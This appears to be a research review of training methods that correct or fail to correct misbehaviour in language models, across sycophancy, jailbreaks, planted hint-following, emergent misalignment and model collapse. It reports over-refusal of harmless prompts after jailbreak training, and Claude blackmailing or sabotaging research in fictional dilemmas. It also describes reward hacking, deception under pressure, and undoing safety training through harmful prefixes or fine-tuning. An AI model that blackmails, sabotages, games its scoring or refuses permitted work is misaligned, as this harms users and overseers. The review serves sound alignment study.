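The jailbreak training used only requests that the model refused in their clean form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives percentages before and after BCT. The sycophancy and jailbreak results come from separately trained versions of each model.

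| Model | Sycophancy training: wrong suggestions resisted | Sycophancy training: MMLU accuracy | Jailbreak training: attack success | Jailbreak training: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 → 61.7 | 61.0 → 61.6 | 54.4 → 2.1 | 95.2 → 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0 | 76.9 → 78.7 | 71.3 → 3.5 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 | 88.8 → 33.7 | 98.1 → 92.4 |
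| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 | 76.4 → 11.0 | 97.1 → 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 90.3 → 89.1 | 67.8 → 2.9 | 98.1 → 73.1 |

BCT reduced sycophancy in every model with little effect on general knowledge. Training each model on its own answers seems to have mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and it resisted fewer wrong suggestions than before training.

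Jailbreak training had a larger side effect. Gemini answered only 73.1% of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, although the test set had just 105 of these. Every training target was a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues did not try to prevent this, but they expected that adding harmless examples would help, as it had for Gupta and colleagues. After ACT, Gemini still answered 95.2% of these prompts, but jailbreaks succeeded 52.2% of the time.

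Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) for sycophancy trained Gemma 3 4B to give matching answers to clean and pressured prompts, but the distance between its activations on the two kinds of prompt grew during training. The model may therefore have learned to respond differently to the pressure while still detecting it, and further training might bring the old response back.

### Anchor pairs

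BCT can also teach a model to ignore too much of the prompt, including instructions it should follow. One remedy is to add anchor pairs, in which the teacher and student both receive the clean prompt. These pairs serve the same purpose as the second term in the backdoor method.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed and tested training methods to mitigate ten flaws in small open models. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and 74% of their 1,601 methods trained on the target model's own outputs. About 63% included an anchor, either a KL penalty towards the original model or a replayed sample of ordinary instruction data.

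One agent's notes on earlier research describe a way to combine the two kinds of pair. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. The student writes an answer to a pressured prompt, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher gives with the clean prompt. A fraction f of the examples are clean-to-clean anchor pairs, and raising f should protect more of the model's abilities. The agent drew this method from its reading, and it is not an experimental result.

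The agents' best method for reducing deception used text instead of probabilities. Gemma-2-2B would state a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradict it under pressure, such as when offered a tip for a welcome answer. The method collected the model's answers to neutral questions, then trained it to give the same answers to pressured versions of those questions. It also trained the model on the neutral versions to keep those answers from changing.

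Other examples taught the model which parts of a prompt to resist. Some passages contained a false statement for the model to correct, while otherwise identical passages contained a true one for it to accept. Without this contrast, the model might have learned to contradict whatever it read. Further examples rewarded it for obeying harmless formatting instructions.

Chen and colleagues report that this method closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The improvement was smaller in a separate audit, where another model invented new situations to provoke deception. The method they selected for that audit reduced deception from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

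Despite the anchors, the methods reported for all ten flaws lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the flaws, including deception. General knowledge stayed level or rose for eight of the ten. The check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so a method could pass it and still do noticeable damage.

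### When the clean answers contain the flaw

These experiments support the idea that a model's own answers can remove a conditional flaw if the developer collects them where the flaw is absent and trains the model on them where it is present. In the two-option case, this training moves the rate under the cue from p_c towards p, so it helps only if p is lower than p_c.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when this condition may not hold. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four flaws, then applied consistency training. One flaw was reward hacking, or exploiting weaknesses in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that works only on the known tests. Another was relying on spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambience. The table gives the average change in each flaw, in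 percentage points, over 20 runs per method.

| Flaw | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani's results for sycophancy were the opposite of those of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic before this training, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues started with normally trained models and kept only examples where the model behaved well on the clean prompt.

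This explains why sycophancy did not fall, but not why it would rise. A rise would mean that either the clean answers were more sycophantic than the pressured ones, or training on them strengthened a general habit of agreeing. The evidence for a rise is weaker with BCT than with ACT. Sycophancy fell in 35% of BCT runs, which is compatible with chance, but in only 10% of ACT runs.

Africa and Mani also ran a control close to raw self-replay, training each flawed model on a single unfiltered answer it had given to each prompt. On average, this reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. As in the GR-SAP experiments, training on a model's uncorrected answers did little to remove its flaws. Most of BCT's large effect on reward hacking therefore seems to come from pairing clean answers with cued prompts.

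Consistency training can also weaken safeguards that it doesn't target. On a separate test of harmful compliance, scored from 0 to 1, the models' average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

If the clean answers contain the flaw, the developer can filter them, as Irpan and colleagues did, or improve the teacher. Chen and colleagues' agents tried the second approach for sycophancy in a two-billion-parameter Qwen model. With plain fine-tuning on any data they could construct, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. When the agents were allowed to train the model to match a frozen copy's probabilities, this rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions on the training method, they reached 26.4% by shifting the teacher's internal activations away from sycophancy before the student learned from it. Each figure comes from a single search, but the order fits the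 rule that the student can copy only the good behaviour its teacher shows.

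## Suppressing a known misbehaviour and testing whether it returns

A correction can work well in initial tests and still fail after the next round of training. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten flaws in small models, but according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the experiments did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

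In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edit removed a misbehaviour immediately, kept it from returning during later training, and left the model's abilities intact. To test whether the behaviour returned, they trained each corrected model further, either on the data that had originally caused the behaviour or on harmless solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

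### Two flawed models

They built two kinds of model organism, the first of which follows planted hints. They trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Four fifths of the questions came with a hint that named a wrong option, such as a fragment of grading code or a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen that option. In the training answers, the reasoning mentions the hint partway through, continues as normal and ends with the wrong option. The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the planted option when given it.

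The second model organism is GPT-OSS-20B after training on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time.

A developer can train directly against the first flaw because its cue is known. He et al. used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning by GPT-5 and the right answer. The second flaw has no identifiable cue, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers by Claude Opus 4.6.

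### Shallow alignment

Their proposed method builds on an explanation of why safety training is so easy to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is often shallow, meaning it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

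In the opposite intervention, the researchers gave safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer. The models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

The depth of safety training affects how much harmful behaviour can return during later training. Let a be the probability that an answer opens without a refusal, and h the probability that harmful content follows such an opening. If answers that open with a refusal are always harmless, the overall harmful rate is a·h. Shallow training reduces a but leaves h unchanged. With h = 0.9, cutting a from 1 to 0.01 reduces the harmful rate from 90% to 0.9%. If later training raises a to 0.5, the rate rises to 45%. The rate would rise to only 5% if the safety training had also reduced h to 0.1.

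Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

They suggest that ordinary safety training leaves h unchanged because it rarely includes answers with harmful openings. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what it would write after one. Self-generated replay has the same gap if all the replayed answers to harmful requests open with refusals, because the replay loss then does not measure what the model would write after a harmful opening.

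Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. One trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The other limits how far later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first few tokens. This second remedy anchors the model to its existing openings, so in a flawed model it would preserve bad openings too.

### Recovering from the model's own bad answers

He and colleagues combined the first remedy with reinforcement learning in a method called PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The flawed model first writes 50 answers to each training prompt, and the researchers store the bad ones. During training, they cut a stored answer at a random point, sample several continuations from the current model, and reward it for recovering, for instance by reaching the right answer even though the stored text had started to follow the hint. The model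 also answers each prompt from the beginning, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

As in GRPO, each reward r counts relative to others in its group:

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for continuations from the same starting point. A positive A makes a continuation more likely. Computing it separately for each starting point keeps the easy cases, where the model starts afresh, from outweighing the hard ones.

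PEARL uses the first part of a stored bad answer only as context and computes the loss only on the continuation. Unlike replay, it therefore does not train the model to imitate its old answers.

PEARL's published objective also subtracts β · KL(new ‖ reference), where the reference is the model at the start of reward training, which is either the flawed model itself or the flawed model after a short supervised warm-up. The researchers set β to zero for the hint-following models, and their settings for the other organism list no KL penalty, so PEARL's results don't show how well it would work with one. A penalty could have preserved some of the flaw. For a model that starts at 70% misbehaviour, with a reward gap of 2 between right and planted answers, the earlier odds formula gives an optimum of 24% misbehaviour at β = 1.

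### Immediate suppression

The comparison included four other methods. Supervised training imitates the good answers. GRPO samples four answers per question and rewards the right option with +1 and the planted one with −1. Gradient ascent raises the loss on answers that follow hints, while training on hint-free examples to protect normal behaviour. Prefix-SFT starts from the same cut-off bad answers as PEARL, but trains the model to imitate a fixed correction sentence followed by a good answer.

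The table gives percentages for the hint-following models, averaged over three runs for each method.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy without / with hint | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without / with hint | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 / 43.0 | 26.1 | 53.8 / 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Flawed model | 45.5 / 14.0 | 70.3 | 46.8 / 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Supervised | 57.2 / 51.1 | 5.9 | 47.4 / 45.6 | 3.9 |
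| Gradient ascent | 56.8 / 31.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 / 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8 / 48.5 | 8.4 | 47.0 / 44.8 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 56.1 / 50.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 / 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after supervised warm-up | 56.0 / 48.6 | 7.2 | 40.8 / 41.6 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 / 55.4 | 2.0 | 49.7 / 48.1 | 1.6 |

PEARL had the best accuracy on both models, but supervised training also removed most of the behaviour. Both methods reduced the exploit rate well below that of the original models, which already followed some hints. Restoring GPT-OSS's original behaviour would have left it with an exploit rate of 26.1%.

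Gradient ascent gave Qwen the lowest exploit rate in the table, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so the exploit rate is not enough by itself to judge a suppression method.

GRPO failed on Qwen without a warm-up, probably because the flawed model answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, which left too few right answers to reinforce. If every question had that chance of success, two thirds of the groups of four would contain no right answer. GRPO also gave a reward of −0.2 to wrong answers other than the planted one, so in a group with no right answer it could reinforce a different wrong answer. PEARL discarded these other wrong answers, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of starting from bad text.

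A small check on 30 hinted questions tested whether models that had stopped giving the planted answer still reasoned towards it. In the flawed model, 33% of correct final answers came with reasoning that pointed to the planted answer. This share fell to at most 7% after every method tried.

After PEARL, the broadly misaligned organism answered 53.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the original model. PEARL's suppression data contained no such questions, so an edit can preserve this ability without replay. The researchers did not test other abilities, such as writing or coding.

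### Training on the bad data again

The next test resembles relearning after unlearning, but with a disposition instead of an ability. These are the exploit rates of the hint-following GPT-OSS models after further training:

| Suppression method | Before further training | 500 bad examples | 2,000 bad examples | 6,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
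| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | – |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

PEARL slowed the return of the behaviour but did not prevent it. Prefix-SFT was no more durable than ordinary supervised training, so showing the model how to recover was not enough here. PEARL may have helped because it rewarded the model's own attempts to recover.

Some of PEARL's advantage may also come from sampling more answers, since it used up to three times as many as GRPO. After 2,000 bad examples, GRPO's exploit rate was 36.3% with four answers per question. With eight, the researchers reported only that it was over 20%. They reported results with equal numbers of samples for both methods only for the broadly misaligned organism.

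On Qwen3-4B, supervised training was more durable than PEARL. Both models had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model's rate was much lower than PEARL's. He and colleagues attribute this to the supervised data targeting the cue directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS received the same data and PEARL was more durable on that model.

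The differences were larger for the broadly misaligned organism. The next table gives its percentage of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both began with a supervised warm-up.

| Model | Before further training | 2,000 bad examples | 18,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Supervised | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
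| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both in PEARL's training and in this test, so PEARL could have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores well. But when Qwen3-235B judged the answers, PEARL's rate of misaligned answers was still 0.5% after 18,000 examples, compared with 13.3% for supervised training. PEARL also did best on 48 new questions. Its advantage over GRPO was smaller without the warm-up and with equal sampling. After 18,000 examples, GRPO gave about 12 misaligned answers out of 800 and PEARL gave one. On Qwen3-8B, supervised training and GRPO both kept misalignment to around 1% or 2%, so PEARL had little room to improve on them.

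The original model became misaligned faster than any of the corrected models in the table. So, as with unlearning, a disposition's quick return is weak evidence that it had survived in the weights. The suppression data, which the original model never received, may have protected the corrected models. Giving the original model the same safety training before the insecure code would make the comparison fairer.

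Other work suggests that both earlier alignment and earlier misalignment can affect later training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models re-align faster if they have been aligned before. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers repeatedly misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 with the same dataset, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Each misalignment left the model less unsafe than the previous misalignment had, and each realignment left it more unsafe than the previous realignment had.

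### Training on harmless data

Training on harmless reasoning data roughly doubled the exploit rates of GPT-OSS models that had been corrected for hint-following, even though the data contained no planted hints. The final exploit rates were 11.1% with supervised training and 4.1% with PEARL.

The results on Qwen3-4B were much closer, at 4.5% for supervised training and 4.0% for PEARL. The rate also fell from 74.8% to 5.2% in the model that GRPO had failed to correct. Since this training can almost remove the behaviour from an uncorrected model, it is a poor test of whether a correction on Qwen will last.

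Reasoning data did not bring back broad misalignment either. After supervised suppression, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning on Python left misalignment roughly unchanged, whatever the models' pretraining mixture. Harmless training can therefore revive, reduce or preserve a disposition, depending on the model and the behaviour.

### Quick repairs and lasting ones

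Fine-tuning can repair misalignment quickly, but the repair may not last. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, some behaviours on a broader test did not fully return to their original levels, and the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly suppress the broad misalignment, while examples from the original subject reverse more of the training that caused it.

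They did not train the repaired models on bad data again, but He and colleagues did so with GPT-OSS after a similar repair using 6,000 secure-code examples. The repair reduced misalignment from 29.5% to 4.6%. Training on 18,000 insecure-code examples then raised it to 16.8%, still below the original model's 26.5%.

Wang and colleagues found internal features associated with misaligned characters, such as a "toxic persona", which the model probably learned in pretraining. Training on insecure code makes these features more active, and suppressing them makes the model behave better. If a repair only reduces the activity of such a feature, further training on bad data could increase it again. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the tests showed no misalignment at that level. Measuring the feature after a repair might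 therefore reveal changes that the model's answers don't show.

### Building a disposition that lasts

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make good behaviour more persistent from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. The table gives the resulting drop in its scores, which run from 0 to 1.

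| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the second model's other behaviour deteriorated much less. The comparison doesn't show that the beneficial traits caused this, because the first model had received no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues note, a large amount of reinforcement learning on any subject might make existing behaviour more persistent.

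A test that put harmful instructions in the prompt used a better control: a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. A prompt asking for bad medical advice reduced the control's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial-trait model's from 0.455 to 0.336. The beneficial-trait model did at least as well as the control on four tests of ability, but it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the control.

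In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI can blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training on about 10,000 answers to similar dilemmas, filtered to exclude misbehaviour, reduced the rate only to 15%. Filtering also had limited effects in GR-SAP. When the researchers instead generated the answers with extra instructions about ethics and removed those instructions before training, as in ThinkSafe, the rate fell to about 3%.

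A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well and improved behaviour more broadly. In the final step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave) in the prompt. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, instead of about 1%.

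To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. The versions first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it tested whether the two kinds of training work together, not whether the earlier gains would last through training that opposed them.

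### The missing comparison with replay

None of these studies compared the same safety edit with and without self-generated replay. The closest case is the experiment that applied gradient ascent to the hint-following models while replaying hint-free examples. But those examples came from the original training data, and the poor results could be due to gradient ascent itself.

The hint-following models would suit the test suggested earlier, in which copies of a flawed model receive the same edit but replay answers from different models. One copy would replay the flawed model's answers to questions without hints, another would replay the original model's answers, and a third would replay nothing. All three would then train on the 2,000 bad examples again.

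This last step matters because the flawed model's hint-free answers would mostly look normal, so all three copies might have similar exploit rates immediately after the correction and differ only in how fast they return to following hints. Cui and colleagues found that clean replay strengthened a planted behaviour, which makes this plausible, but their experiment did not include a safety edit.

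## Training on one's own outputs over many generations

A developer who edits a model several times may generate new replay data from the latest version before each edit. Each version then learns partly from the one before, and small errors can build up. Research on model collapse covers an extreme case, in which every model trains mostly or entirely on its predecessor's text. Rare outputs disappear first, and eventually the text may stop making sense. A disposition could fade, persist or grow over repeated edits.

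### How sampling loses rare behaviour

Suppose 1% of a model's answers show some behaviour, and a developer samples 500 answers. The chance that none of them shows it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. For a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers, the chance is 61%. If the next model copied the sample's frequencies exactly, neither it nor any later model would ever show a behaviour that was absent from the sample.

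This applies equally to good and bad behaviour. If a model correctly refuses a kind of dangerous request that makes up one prompt in a thousand, the sample is as likely to miss those refusals as it is to miss an equally rare lapse.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed what happens over many rounds. If p_k is the rate of the behaviour in generation k and n is the number of samples, then

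n · p_{k+1} ~ Binomial(n, p_k).

On average, each model shows the behaviour at the same rate as its predecessor, so the expected rate stays constant across generations. But a model with a rate of 0% or 100% produces no exceptions for its successor to learn from, so every chain of models eventually gets stuck at one of these two rates. Because the expected rate stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% eventually disappears in 99% of chains and reaches 100% in the other 1%.

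A rare behaviour can take many rounds to disappear by chance. If the first sample contains c examples of it, the chance of losing it by round k is about exp(−c · g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−g_k). With five examples in 500, the chance is 0.7% after one round, 42% after ten and about 90% after a hundred. In chains where the behaviour survives ten rounds, its average rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Chance alone explains this increase, because the average leaves out the chains that lost the behaviour, but someone who looked only at the surviving chains might conclude that training on self-generated text strengthens it.

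The developer's sampling settings can also favour common behaviour over rare behaviour. A temperature T below 1 makes a model's likely choices even more likely. If the first token decides between two behaviours, this temperature raises their odds to the power 1/T. After five rounds at T = 0.9, a 70% behaviour would reach 81% and a 10% behaviour would fall to 2.4%. Nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, can remove a rare behaviour entirely. With a limit of 95%, a first token with a probability of 1% would never be sampled if the alternative had a probability of 99%.

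### Model collapse and the original data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Meta's small language model OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the training passages, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, but training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw a random tenth of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

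Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have generated. Shumailov and colleagues explain that limited model capacity and imperfect training add errors to those from sampling. A chain of models trained this way can therefore introduce new behaviour as well as lose old behaviour. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so rare wording was less likely to appear than with ordinary sampling.

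*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add each generation's synthetic data to it. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model of language and found that collapse was unavoidable with synthetic data alone, but avoidable if the synthetic share stayed below a certain limit. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later theoretical result in which collapse persists even with mixed data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

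A developer without the original data can't use this remedy, but could instead generate more text in each round than in the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that for this to work, the number of samples must keep growing, and faster than linearly if the estimates are unbiased. In the two-option case, each round adds random error with a variance of about p(1−p)/n, so the total error stays limited only if the sum of 1/n over all rounds is finite. Sample sizes that grow linearly (500, 1,000, 1,500) therefore grow too slowly, while sizes that grow with the square of the round number (500, 2,000, 4,500) are enough.

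The developer can also save a large sample from the first model and reuse it in every round. This prevents drift away from the first model, but it preserves that model's flaws. The original data might also preserve those flaws if they came from it.

A single round of replay from a frozen teacher samples the teacher's outputs only once, so sampling error does not accumulate. If the teacher shows a behaviour in 1% of its outputs, the rate measured in 500 samples has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The new model also starts from the old weights, so it may well keep a behaviour that the replay data misses.

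### Seven traits over repeated fine-tuning

The sampling model treats a behaviour as a simple frequency. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to traits in real language models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), emotional mysticism ("bliss"), pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. The first model in each chain learned one trait from a small set of examples. It then answered everyday requests for advice, and the next model trained on its answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's responses to 12 test questions from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first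 model's.

In the main fine-tuning experiments, each round restarted from the original model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. Most traits held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some chains the trait lasted 20 rounds without growing.

Smaller datasets gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40. With 26 initial examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth round. When Roe and colleagues reran cases of growth with new random seeds, traits grew in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same first model but in only one of 170 that retrained it. The result for retrained models makes growth look more fragile than it is, because many of them had never properly learned the trait. Among the runs that reused the first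 model, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 and lucky in none of 20.

Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers amplified the trait in 12 of 270 runs, including two for misalignment. Amplification usually made the models less coherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis. But some sycophantic models still sounded fluent while praising users for dangerous plans, such as stopping their medication.

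The main exception was DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each round continued from the previous weights, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment slightly. The lucky trait grew across a wide range of settings. When each round restarted from the original weights, traits mostly did not grow.

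The difference probably arises because ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to show a trait as often as its predecessor did, while DPO with these pairs rewards whatever distinguishes the predecessor from the original model, and so keeps pushing in the same direction. If one short round can raise a trait's log-odds by at most s, five continuous rounds can raise them by up to 5s, but restarting each time limits the total to s. Continuing from the previous weights was not enough by itself, since the traits did not grow in a test that trained one model continuously on its own documents.

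These experiments used small datasets and only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The 15-point threshold also means a trait could grow slowly without counting as amplified.

### A bias that grew

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that training a model on its own outputs increased a bias it had already learned from human text. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then on biographies the model had written. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography (seeded generation) or wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones (few-shot generation).

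To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men's biographies and its accuracy on women's. The gender gap in the table is the root mean square of these differences. After the initial training on human text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points and accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, was 42.1%.

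| Later training text | Starting weights each round | Highest later gap | Final gap | Final MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same human biographies | Previous round | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Own text, seeded | Previous round | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Own text, few-shot | Previous round | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Own text, seeded | Same earlier model | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Own text, few-shot | Same earlier model | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

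When the control model was trained on human biographies, its MMLU score also fell, so repeated training on one narrow kind of text explains part of the lost ability. But its gender gap did not grow, which suggests that the self-written text caused the increase in bias.

Much of the increase came in the first round of training on self-written text, when the gap rose by about 3 to 4 points while MMLU changed little. Over five rounds with seeded generation and continuous training, the gap for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women, and the gap for attorneys from 21 to 49 points in favour of men.

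The evidence for steady growth is weaker. In one series, the gap went from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in successive rounds, and Proskurina and colleagues give no error bars. In the few-shot series with continuous training, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value. By then, the model's MMLU score was at chance, so it may have lost some of the knowledge behind its stereotypes. With seeded generation and continuous training, two other measures moved in opposite directions. One bias score doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02, while the model's preference for stereotypical sentences in another test fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

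### What the learner already believes

The theory of iterated learning offers one explanation for why the traits Roe and colleagues studied tended to fade while this bias grew. Researchers developed it to study how languages change as each generation learns from the previous one. It predicts that a chain of learners will eventually reflect what the learners were inclined to believe from the start, whatever the first learner was taught.

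Let h be a hypothesis about how to behave, such as "flatter the user", and let P₀(h) be its prior probability, the learner's belief before it sees any data. A learner with hypothesis h produces data d with probability p(d|h). The next learner applies Bayes' rule and picks a hypothesis h′ at random according to its updated beliefs. The probability of moving from h to h′ is

T(h → h′) = Σ_d p(d|h) · p(d|h′) · P₀(h′) / p(d),

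where p(d) is the overall probability of the data under the prior. Multiplying both sides by P₀(h) makes the right-hand side symmetric in h and h′. Moves in the two directions therefore balance when each hypothesis has its prior probability, and the chain settles into that distribution. More data per generation slows this down but doesn't change the end point. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, describe the result as learners eventually being taught nothing they don't already know.

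This version returns to the prior without exaggerating it. If the prior gives flattery a 60% chance, learners will flatter in 60% of generations. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. They proved that such a chain ends at a peak of the prior, so a 60% leaning can become permanent. Their theorem assumes every learner starts with the same prior, and they acknowledge that real language models meet its conditions only approximately.

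Restarting from the same model each round roughly fits this assumption. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model showed weakly or not at all, so the theory predicts that these traits will fade, slowly if each round has plenty of data. Proskurina and colleagues' model already associated professions with gender, so restarting could not remove the bias. But its gap was only 10.3 points before it saw any of the biographies, so a simple return to the prior should have reduced the gap from 13.2. Something must also have strengthened the dominant pattern. One possible cause is that they sampled at a temperature of 0.9.

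Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory on language. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations, each time restarting from the same base model and using 50,000 passages the model had written. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rare irregular verb forms such as "wrung" became regular by the third generation, while the common form "went" mostly survived.

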